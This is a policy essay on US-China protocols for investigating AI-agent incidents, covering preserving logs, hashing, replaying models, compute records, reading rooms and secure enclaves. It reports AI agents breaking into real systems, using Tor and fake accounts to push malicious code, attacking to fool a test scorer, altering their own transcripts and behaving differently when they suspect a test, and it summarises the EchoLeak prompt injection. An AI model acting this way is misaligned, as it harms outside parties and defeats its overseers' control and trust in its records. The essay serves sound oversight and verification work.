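Companies can also destroy evidence by fixing the problem. A developer whose agent has just broken into another company will want to change its instructions or retrain it, and each change makes the system less like the one that did the damage. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act partly addresses this. After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. Once it has told them, it may go ahead, and it does not have to keep a copy of the original. The Act also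 excludes military systems and pre-release research, so it probably would not have covered OpenAI's test.

A US-China protocol could go a little further and require the company to save an exact copy of the model, its settings and its instructions, after which it could make any repairs it wanted. In July, the most urgent item to save would have been OpenAI's internal prototype, because developers may replace a research model after only a few weeks and no one outside the company would have had a copy.

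### How long the records last

Retention periods vary widely. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a breach of its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. Thirty days is short for diplomacy. After the Dogger Bank shooting, Britain and Russia took about five weeks to sign the agreement that set up their inquiry.

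The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, and providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. These duties take effect in stages. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Network logs would show that traffic had left a laboratory, but not what an agent was trying to do. Six months is still a reasonable opening proposal for agent logs, because Beijing already imposes that period on its own companies. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs for a default period, extend it when an investigation requires, and store logs longer for agents in riskier work.

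The 30-day figure covers customers' use of a model, but the July intrusion came from an internal test. Records of internal tests can last much longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. One happened in January, and the company found it only in August.

Anthropic had the January transcripts, but its first search missed them. That search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. After discovering the gap, the company searched about 481 million. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further cases of similar severity. Because a first search can miss relevant records, a protocol should require the responding state to say which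 records the company searched and how. The requesting state can help narrow the search by supplying dates and network addresses.

### Lodging a hash with the other side

To lodge a hash, OpenAI would run a log file through a public formula such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and Washington would send the string to Beijing. When the log arrived, Chinese experts would run it through the same formula and compare the two strings. They couldn't work backwards from the string to the log, but before the log arrived they could guess the contents of a short or predictable file and hash each guess until one matched. To prevent this, OpenAI would add a long random number to the file before hashing it and reveal the number only when it handed over the file.

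A single hash for the whole log has a practical drawback. Beijing could not check a log with some entries removed, so the company would have to release everything or nothing. A hash tree solves this:

- The company adds a random number to each entry and hashes the entries separately.
- It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until one hash is left. It lodges that hash, along with the number of entries.
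- To prove later that a particular entry was in the log, it releases the entry, its random number and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. For a log of about a million entries, that means 20 hashes.

The company can then withhold entries that contain trade secrets, and the other side can still see how many it withheld and where they fall in the log. If the company withheld 40 entries from the minute of the break-in, the other side would have reason to ask why.

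The same formula works on model weights. Before a replay, someone Beijing trusts would need access to the machine to check that the file about to run has the hash Beijing holds, because a dishonest company could read out the right characters while running a different model. A genuine match would show that the file has not changed since the company lodged the hash, but not that this model caused the harm. To show that, investigators would need what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties a piece of behaviour to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents behind it. They list this as an unsolved problem.

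A hash cannot reveal edits made before it was lodged, so its date matters. If OpenAI had lodged one on 20 July, the day it concluded that its agents were probably responsible, a suspicious Chinese official could have pointed out that the break-in had begun nine days earlier, leaving time to edit the logs. Laboratories could narrow this gap by lodging a hash of all their agent logs every day, whether or not anything had gone wrong. An entry from 11 July that somebody edited on the 20th would then fail the check. Neither government has proposed this, and it would not expose a state that planned an attack and wrote misleading logs from the start.

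The order in which the two sides exchange material also matters. A requesting state has to show some evidence to open an inquiry, but if it hands over everything at the start, a guilty responding state could forge logs to fit. Beijing could first give the date and the target, wait for the American hashes of OpenAI's logs, and then provide the times, addresses and commands from the victim's servers. If both sides' clocks were accurate and those commands matched the tool calls in the already hashed log second by second, Beijing would have good reason to think the log genuine.

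The chain of custody should include each file's hash at every transfer. This is routine for a seized hard disk. Dehghantanha and Homayoun think custody methods are much weaker for AI evidence that passes between organisations, partly because retrieval stores and agent memories keep changing. A copy shows their contents only at the moment it was made, which may not be the moment of the incident.

### Which records test which cause

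Investigators also have to choose which records to examine. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups and identify the records that could reveal each.

System factors exist before the task begins and include the training data and methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools). Contextual factors, such as an unclear request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page that contains hidden commands, come with the task. Cognitive errors occur while the agent works, when it overlooks or misunderstands something, makes a bad choice or carries out a good plan badly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to describe visible failures and do not assume that agents think as people do.

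| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, history of changes to the system | Yes | No | No |
| User's requests, outside text the model read, details of its tools | No | Yes | No |
| Written reasoning, responses and actions, time stamps and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model version, the random seed and similar settings belong on the list too, mainly because investigators need them to reconstruct what happened.

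In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant give away private data without the user doing anything. The public notices described the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email as the model received it, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences.

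Uncertainty about why an AI agent acted is far more dangerous between governments. If an agent in an American laboratory breaks into a Chinese server, a staff member may have told it to, a third party may have planted a command on a web page it read, or its training may have made it reckless. The server's records could look identical in all three cases. Beijing should therefore first request the instructions and outside text that the model received, which would test the first two explanations. The Ezell scheme has no separate category for a government order. Such an order would count as part of the task and would be in the same records as a badly worded instruction.

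A model's written reasoning can mislead investigators, even though it seems to be the most useful record because it bears on every kind of cause. On 30 July Anthropic told the public that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as the models had written. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation and conceded that it should not have relied on Claude's statements about what it believed.

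The main evidence came from an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic showed the tool results from the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning contained clear acknowledgments of such signs in about 1% of its steps. If Washington had passed the July explanation to Beijing as an established fact, it would have had to retract that explanation six weeks later. A joint report could avoid this by quoting what the model wrote and leaving open whether those words explain what it did.

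### What each level of access can establish

Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented case in which three parties investigate the same system. In the case, an AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

The model's developer has white-box access. It reports with high confidence that the behaviour came from corrupted examples in the data it used for fine-tuning (a later round of training for a specific purpose). The financial firm has grey-box access, which here means the logs, instructions, retrieval store and tool records, but not the weights or training data. It can show with medium confidence that a suspicious document in the retrieval store does not produce the behaviour on its own and that the firm's safety checks ran as configured. A regulator with black-box access can show that the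 assistant gives harmful advice systematically, but it can't tell whether the fault is in the model or its inputs. The developer has since updated the model, so the regulator is no longer testing the version that caused the harm.

White-box methods that trace behaviour back to training data are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indications of a cause rather than proof. They also insist that investigators keep open the possibility that the system did harm while working as built, without being attacked.

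In a dispute between states, it makes sense to start with grey-box evidence. A request for training data or weights would be reasonable if the deployment records contained no instruction to attack but the behaviour still looked too well aimed to be accidental.

### Running the model again

Replay can help show whether a system would behave this way without being ordered to. The fullest public example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had been running capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*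 (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43 in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After failing with the permitted methods, Mythos 5 concluded that the target took software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and picked a project there. The project belonged to a real developer uninvolved in the exercise. The model used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get past GitHub's sign-up checks. It then submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. The developer never accepted it, and AISI found no real harm.

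The institute and Anthropic analysed the incident separately, discussed their findings with each other and published on the same day in October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) summarises the British work, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give the details. Their replay went as follows:

1. They stopped the original transcript just before the model submitted its malicious code and had the software compress everything so far into the usual summary.
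2. They edited the summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet connection made up the responses from its tools, so the model could not hurt anyone.
4. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the developer and the limits of the exercise.

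After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still attacked in every sample with all 16 edits in place. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Without these variations, investigators might have accepted that the model did not know its target was real. Five other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Of the seven models compared, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack.

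The institute then built 100 simulated exercises to find out how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Mythos 5.1, a later version, did so in 0.3%.

Figures like these would support a government's claim that its company's agent acted on its own, because they show that the model is prone to attacking outsiders without being told to. But such a model can also be ordered to attack, so investigators would still need the logs to determine whether anyone gave an order in the disputed case.

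Replay can also miss causes outside the model. In some of AISI's exercises, a configuration error meant that the instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that in 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with such instructions, the model tried to attack the forbidden route. If investigators had rewritten the task for a replay and corrected the error, they would have removed part of the explanation for the model's behavior.

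The results also depend on small details of how the transcript is edited. When Anthropic reran the model from edited transcripts of the PyPI incident, a single line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet stopped every attempt to upload the package by the original route. A reminder about the limits of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. This may partly explain why AISI's edits, which were in a summary of earlier work, had so little effect. Two hostile governments could each choose the edits that suited them, so they should agree on the edits and how to score the results before anyone runs the model.

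The same model may also act differently each time it gets the same input, so replays can only estimate how often a behaviour occurs. In one of the four incidents, an internal Anthropic research model broke into other people's systems and stopped after identifying them as real. When Anthropic reran the model, it usually continued the attack. A small number of replays can therefore make a behaviour look more or less common than it is. If 25 replays produce no attack, the true rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Investigators would need about a thousand replays to have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour as rare as Mythos 5.1's 0.3% at least once.

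The hardest problem is that the model may suspect a test. In 89% of the simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their replay of the incident. A model may attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real, or behave better if it thinks someone is testing its conduct. The American and British investigators, Anthropic and AISI, both found that newer Claude models attacked much less, but they disagreed on why. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, while AISI could not rule out that the models had recognised the test.

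cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's own figures for how often awareness of a test influenced what a model chose to do: 36% of audit transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. The post complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how, or how much, the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a replay could do real damage in a dispute between rivals. Suppose the Americans replay an incident in front of Chinese experts and the model declines to attack. The experts might conclude that somebody must have ordered the original attack, when the model had only detected that it was being observed. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated, so a replay that repeats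 the behaviour is useful evidence. A replay that fails to repeat it should count for little, and the protocol should forbid either side from presenting it as proof of human direction.

### What the machines' owners can add

The company that runs the machines, which may not be the one that runs the model, keeps several kinds of compute records. Scheduling software records which account started a job, when, and on how many chips. The data centre keeps an inventory of its chips and measures how heavily they are used and how much power they draw. A cloud company also records which customer rented the machines, how the customer paid and where they signed in from.

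In the altered July case, these records could have confirmed that the agents were running on OpenAI's machines during the break-in, under the account of the team responsible for the test. Investigators could also check for runs missing from the logs by comparing the logs with the machine time billed. Suppose the logs contain two billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of agent output, and one server produces 5,000 tokens a second. That output should have taken 400,000 seconds of server time, or about 111 hours. If the data centre billed the account for 300 hours, investigators should ask about the other 189. Speed depends on the length of the text, and servers may sit idle while agents wait for their tools, so the comparison is rough and only a large gap would justify a further request.

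Compute records show that a job ran, but they don't reliably show what it did, because the customer chooses the job's name and a cloud company usually does not look inside the machines it rents out. Records of chips in Virginia do not show where the person giving the instructions was, and the customer may be a front company or somebody using a stolen account. A developer or ministry that runs its own data centre could alter the compute records along with the logs.

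Tracing a break-in back to a data centre can be difficult, because an agent's commands can reach the victim from a different machine than the one running the model. In the AISI incident, the agent reached GitHub through Tor and proxy services. If the developer had been Chinese and had asked Beijing for help, GitHub's address records alone would probably not have led anyone to a British government institute. The institute found the incident because its own staff saw data leaving.

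Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, cause the greatest difficulty. A user can run one on a rented server in a third country, on office machines or on hacked computers. The user doesn't need an account with the developer, so the developer has no log of what was run. Even if the American and Chinese governments both handed over every compute record from every large data centre they know about, those records might not include the job involved in the incident. The same problem arises when someone runs a model from stolen weights.

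Investigators might still recognise the model from its style or behaviour, but this would identify who made it, not who used it. If a Chinese open-weight model broke into an American hospital's network, the operator could be in Shanghai, Ohio or anywhere else. A protocol should state explicitly that a model's origin is not evidence of who ran it, and that failure to find the computing job in either country's records does not clear anyone.

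### The evidence list

A protocol could set out its evidence roughly in the order in which investigators would use it.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show | How somebody could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and chain of custody | That a file has not changed since a known time | That the file was honest to begin with | Edit the file first and hash it afterwards |
| Victim's server logs | What the intruder did, and when | Who or what sent the commands | Invent entries, or leave out embarrassing ones |
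| Agent's instructions, inputs and tool calls | What people and web pages told the agent, and what it then did | Orders given by word of mouth or outside the logged system | Delete a run, or write innocent instructions in advance |
| Agent's written reasoning | How the model explained its actions as it worked | Whether the explanation was the real cause | Rewrite the text, or train the model to leave things out |
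| Compute records | When a job ran, on which chips and under whose account | What the job did, or anything about machines outside the records | Use a front company, or alter the records if the developer owns the machines |
| Saved model version | Which model is available for testing | That this model caused the incident | Save a different or repaired version |
| Replay | Whether, and how often, the model repeats the behaviour in similar conditions | Whether somebody ordered it in this case | Choose convenient edits, or swap the model |
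| Training data and history | Whether training may have produced the behaviour | Who wanted it, unless the records contain instructions | Withhold a data set, or supply a cleaned one |

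## Letting the other side's experts examine secret material

A state often has good reason to hide the records that could clear it. An agent's log may show that nobody ordered a break-in, but it also contains a working method for breaking in. Competitors could use the agent's written reasoning to train their own models. Deployment records include whatever customers typed, and the model weights and training history are even more valuable. A government that withholds all this will look guilty, but handing it over may do the government more harm than the incident did.

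Outsiders have already examined this kind of evidence at a company whose agents had caused an incident. But they were friendly to the company, which had invited them, and they hoped companies would keep inviting them.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the July intrusion, OpenAI let three people investigate how its agents had behaved. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

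On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six came from METR: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added one about whether the test had encouraged the misconduct. OpenAI also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training and their later intrusions into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The terms excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated itself.

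OpenAI also kept a good deal of control over the inquiry. The investigators could not search its systems and had to ask staff for data, although nine researchers spoke to them in some depth. They could not run the internal prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version.

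| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, about 285 by the end | Nothing with confidence, because they did not know how complete the data was |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | How the agents reasoned about ethical limits, and that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete account of the period |

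The investigators found gaps in their transcripts by checking them against a copy OpenAI had supplied of the unauthorised message board where the agents left each other messages. Of 100 messages picked at random, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only 3 of those to a transcript they held. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another 6 to a probable author.

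The extra data changed the account considerably. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers, the explanation given in July. The investigators learned only on the last visit that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations they found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the scorer, not people. The investigators could not rule out subtler changes, which hashing the transcripts afterwards would not reveal.

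A rival government would care most about the agents' instructions. All or nearly all of the agents had started with tasks from a hacking benchmark and were instructed to use only one specified flaw in the target software. That supports OpenAI's claim that it never intended the break-in. But the finding depends partly on OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they could not search OpenAI's servers themselves.

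The team also could not read everything it received. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and if the average was three million, one person reading full-time would need about a hundred years to read them all. The team therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the team.

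Critics thought the terms far too narrow. They objected to the tiny team, the missing prototype and a period that ended just before the agents went deeper into OpenAI's systems. Some refused to call the inquiry independent, since OpenAI could edit the report and decide whether to invite its authors back. METR replies that root causes were outside the agreed scope, and that OpenAI was forthcoming and supplied more data when asked. It also says OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the report marks. It stands by its findings but concedes that the worry that a harsh report might deter other companies from inviting investigators influenced its judgement calls in drafting.

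OpenAI could have refused the return visits, so its agreement to them supports METR's view of the company's conduct. The visits are also a warning for a protocol between states, because if OpenAI had stopped cooperating on 31 July, the published account would have rested on less than a third of the relevant activity.

METR wants much more access for serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It says investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct events, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest inquiries, METR would add ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the resulting model behaves differently. METR accepts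 that an investigation on this scale could take weeks or months.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Both leading American companies have since given outsiders longer access, though to assess risks in general rather than to investigate a single incident. Earlier reviews at Anthropic involved less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an assessment of the company's reasoning conducted for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing.

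Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a move to employee-like access for a METR team. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets the evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators have company equipment and workspace.

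A METR study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving shows the limits of this arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR published its estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers who trust METR still learned something, but a rival government would have had to accept the estimate without being able to check it.

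OpenAI followed in November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under a protocol that includes a procedure for settling disputes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control.

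*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces terms between Apollo and OpenAI, some of which would suit a protocol between states. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. It can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the statement or Apollo establishes the point independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Between governments, a rule like this would turn an engineer's remark into an official statement and put any refusal on the record.

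Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees, though he is glad the pilot exists. On 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work, which might prevent a definite finding.

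### If the visitors worked for a rival government

American evaluators have a lot to lose by leaking secrets. The company can sue them and deny them further access, and its competitors can shut them out too. An expert sent by the Chinese government would return to China, beyond the reach of American courts, and the government might welcome any secrets they remembered. OpenAI treated even some statistics about transcript length as trade secrets when it gave METR access. It would presumably withhold much more from a Chinese government expert.

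A supervised room with no network connection protects a model's weights fairly well, because they are too large for visitors to memorise or copy into a notebook. A model with a trillion parameters, for example, takes up about a terabyte at one byte each. The room does little to protect ideas, since a clever training method or an unknown flaw in widely used software may fit in two sentences.

The Chinese experts would also distrust the Americans. METR accepted OpenAI's word that its transcripts were unredacted and used OpenAI's own model to read them, but Chinese experts would do neither. They could bring an open-weight Chinese model and run it on an isolated machine in the room, provided the Americans could inspect the machine beforehand and keep its storage afterwards. Their questions would also reveal what Chinese intelligence already knew.

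National laws can also restrict what visiting experts are shown. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign visitor as an export to that visitor's country. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Each government would need to prepare licences or exemptions in advance, or the experts could spend the first month waiting for permission.

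### Reading rooms and managed access

The simplest arrangement is a reading room on the holder's premises. For the altered July case it could work as follows:

1. OpenAI loads the logs onto computers with no network connection, and the Chinese visitors check them against the hashes that Beijing already holds.
2. The visitors leave their phones and other devices outside.
3. They read and search the logs, in which OpenAI has blacked out agreed categories such as customer data and unpatched software flaws.
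4. When they object to a blacked-out passage, OpenAI has to offer some other way of showing that it is irrelevant.
5. Their notes stay in the room until both sides have cleared them.

The fourth step comes from managed access, a procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. When inspectors visit a site because another state suspects a violation, the inspected state may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists, or ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exchange, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covers is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look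 in from the doorway.

Random selection would also work well for logs. If OpenAI blacked out 400 entries, the visitors could pick 20 at random for one member of their team to read in full. If OpenAI had improperly hidden 40 of the 400, there would be about a 12% chance that none of those 40 were among the 20 picked. The company could not know which entries the visitors would choose, so it would have good reason to black out only what it was entitled to hide.

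Chemical inspectors have some advantages that AI investigators would lack. They know what to look for, because a nerve agent is the same molecule everywhere and the treaty lists the relevant chemicals. Nobody can draw up a similar list of phrases that amount to an order to attack. Plant staff can also cover a machine with a sheet to hide its design and leave the rest of the building open to inspection, but in an AI agent's log the secret and the evidence may be the same line. Chemical plants are slow to clean and traces can survive for a long time, whereas someone can delete a file in a second.

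Governments have practised managed access in exercises, but no state is known to have demanded one of the convention's challenge inspections, so managed access is unproven in a real confrontation. Reading rooms have a better record. Microsoft has let Chinese officials examine Windows source code under a programme that dates from 2003, and in 2016 it opened a centre in Beijing for these reviews. Microsoft accepted the risk that readers would find flaws and not report them.

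However, the code that experts examine may not be the code in use. Britain had this problem with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which from 2010 paid for a centre in Banbury where security-cleared British staff examined its products. For years the staff could not confirm that the source code they were reading matched the software running in British networks. They blamed poor engineering rather than deceit, but where investigators cannot check for a match, a dishonest laboratory could show them the wrong model.

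### A building in a third country

Moving the evidence to a third country, such as Switzerland or Singapore, would stop either side from controlling the room where experts examine it. The state that holds the evidence would send an encrypted copy and bring the key separately. Local guards would control the doors, and both delegations would watch the staff wipe the machines at the end. Visiting experts might speak more freely in a building that the other side's security service had not prepared.

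Such access has worked for a small, fixed piece of evidence. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, Moscow concealed the flight recorders it had recovered. In January 1993 Russia gave the tapes to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, and a French laboratory read them in Paris. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the tapes held no technology worth stealing.

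Even when the material is examined in a neutral location, its holder still chooses what to send. In 2018, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky opened a centre in Zurich where governments and customers could review its source code, and it moved some of its data processing to Switzerland. The United States still banned sales of its software in 2024. US officials were concerned that the Russian government could pressure the company, and a review of the code could not resolve that concern.

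Moving a copy of model weights to a third country adds a risk of theft, either in transit or by that country's intelligence service. A neutral building makes more sense for the victim's server records and for extracts that the holder has already agreed to disclose.

### Queries that the holder runs

The holder can also keep the data and let visitors query it. The visitors would write a query, such as a search for every instruction that a person typed between 1 and 13 July and that mentions Hugging Face. The holder's engineers would check that the query did not seek unrelated secrets, then run it while the visitors watched.

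The investigators in the METR inquiry used this method for data they did not hold. An OpenAI researcher helped them examine nearly 19 million files and directories that did not follow the agents' usual message format, and they concluded that these did not look like deliberate communication. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, which let the investigators check a timeline they had reconstructed.

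Each answer reveals little, but a series of answers can reveal a lot. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one possibility among about a million, so a protocol would need to cap the number of queries and let the holder reject a series that was beginning to reveal something unrelated to the incident.

A dishonest holder could run the query on a doctored copy or rig the search software. The visitors' best defence is to ask about things they already know, as METR's team did with the message board. Beijing could choose 100 commands at random from the victim's server records and ask OpenAI to find the agent's action that produced each one. If OpenAI had removed 3% of the activity, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one command had no match.

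The test is much weaker against a small, careful deletion. If OpenAI had removed one transcript out of 1,300, and the agent in it had sent an average share of the commands, a random sample of 100 commands would reveal the deletion only about 7% of the time. Beijing should therefore also check the commands that look most deliberate. Even then, it could not detect a missing conversation between two employees, because that conversation would have left no trace on the victim's servers.

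### Information barriers and secure hardware

Arms-control scientists have worked for decades on how to check a secret object without seeing it. A detailed measurement of the gamma rays and neutrons that a nuclear warhead gives off would help confirm that it is real, but would also reveal its design. An information barrier is a sealed system between the detector and the inspector that makes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and displays only a result, usually a green or a red light.

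One kind of information barrier checks whether plutonium is present, whether its isotope ratio is typical of weapons, and whether its mass exceeds a threshold. Another compares the object with a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The owner worries that the device will leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that somebody has rigged it to give a passing result. A common answer is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and another to take apart. The owner keeps the device that measured the warhead, since it may still hold secrets.

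In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a version of warhead inspection in which the detector never records the secret. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 300 counts at some point on the detector, and the two sides have agreed on a total of 1,000. The owner secretly preloads that point with 700 counts, and every other point with the number it needs to reach the same total. A genuine warhead then brings every point to about 1,000, so the inspectors see a flat image that contains no design information. A fake that added only 200 counts at the first point would leave a visible dip to 900. The inspectors randomly choose which preloaded detectors to use with the accepted warhead and which with the one under test, so that the owner can't prepare a preload to suit a fake.

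The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed information barriers together from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one jointly. Both projects demonstrated equipment, but no arms treaty has used an information barrier to verify warheads.

Secure hardware offers something similar for AI. Some processors have a protected area, or enclave, whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A replay inside one might go like this:

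1. Experts from both countries write and inspect a program that runs the model 1,000 times on the agreed scenario and counts the attacks.
2. The enclave loads the program, the model and the logs in encrypted form.
3. The processor signs a statement containing hashes of everything it loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The program releases only the number of attacks, and the visitors check the signature and hashes.

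The visitors would learn how often the model attacks but would never see its weights or reasoning. Some information might still leak through timing or power use. A bigger weakness is that the model's holder usually has physical control of the machine. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment extract secret keys from current enclaves and forge the signed statement. Both sides would therefore have to guard the server, perhaps in a neutral building. American companies also design most of these processors, so Beijing might suspect a backdoor, and Washington would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

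Cloud companies already sell this technology to customers who want to hide their data from the provider, but no rival governments are known to have used it to settle a dispute.

Logs are easier to forge than warheads, which weakens the comparison between them. An owner can't easily counterfeit the radiation from several kilograms of plutonium, but a log is only text, and an enclave will process a forged log just as it would a real one. A warhead inspector also has a fixed question with a short answer, while incident investigators often find out what to ask by reading the material. METR's team added a search for altered transcripts only on its third visit, after noticing examples in other work. An enclave would suit narrow questions that both sides can write down in advance, such as how often a model attacks or whether a file matches its hash, but it would be a poor way to find out why an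 incident happened.

### A trusted intermediary

The remaining option is to let someone both sides trust see everything and report only the conclusions. Commercial rivals did this for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, without having to show the models to one another.

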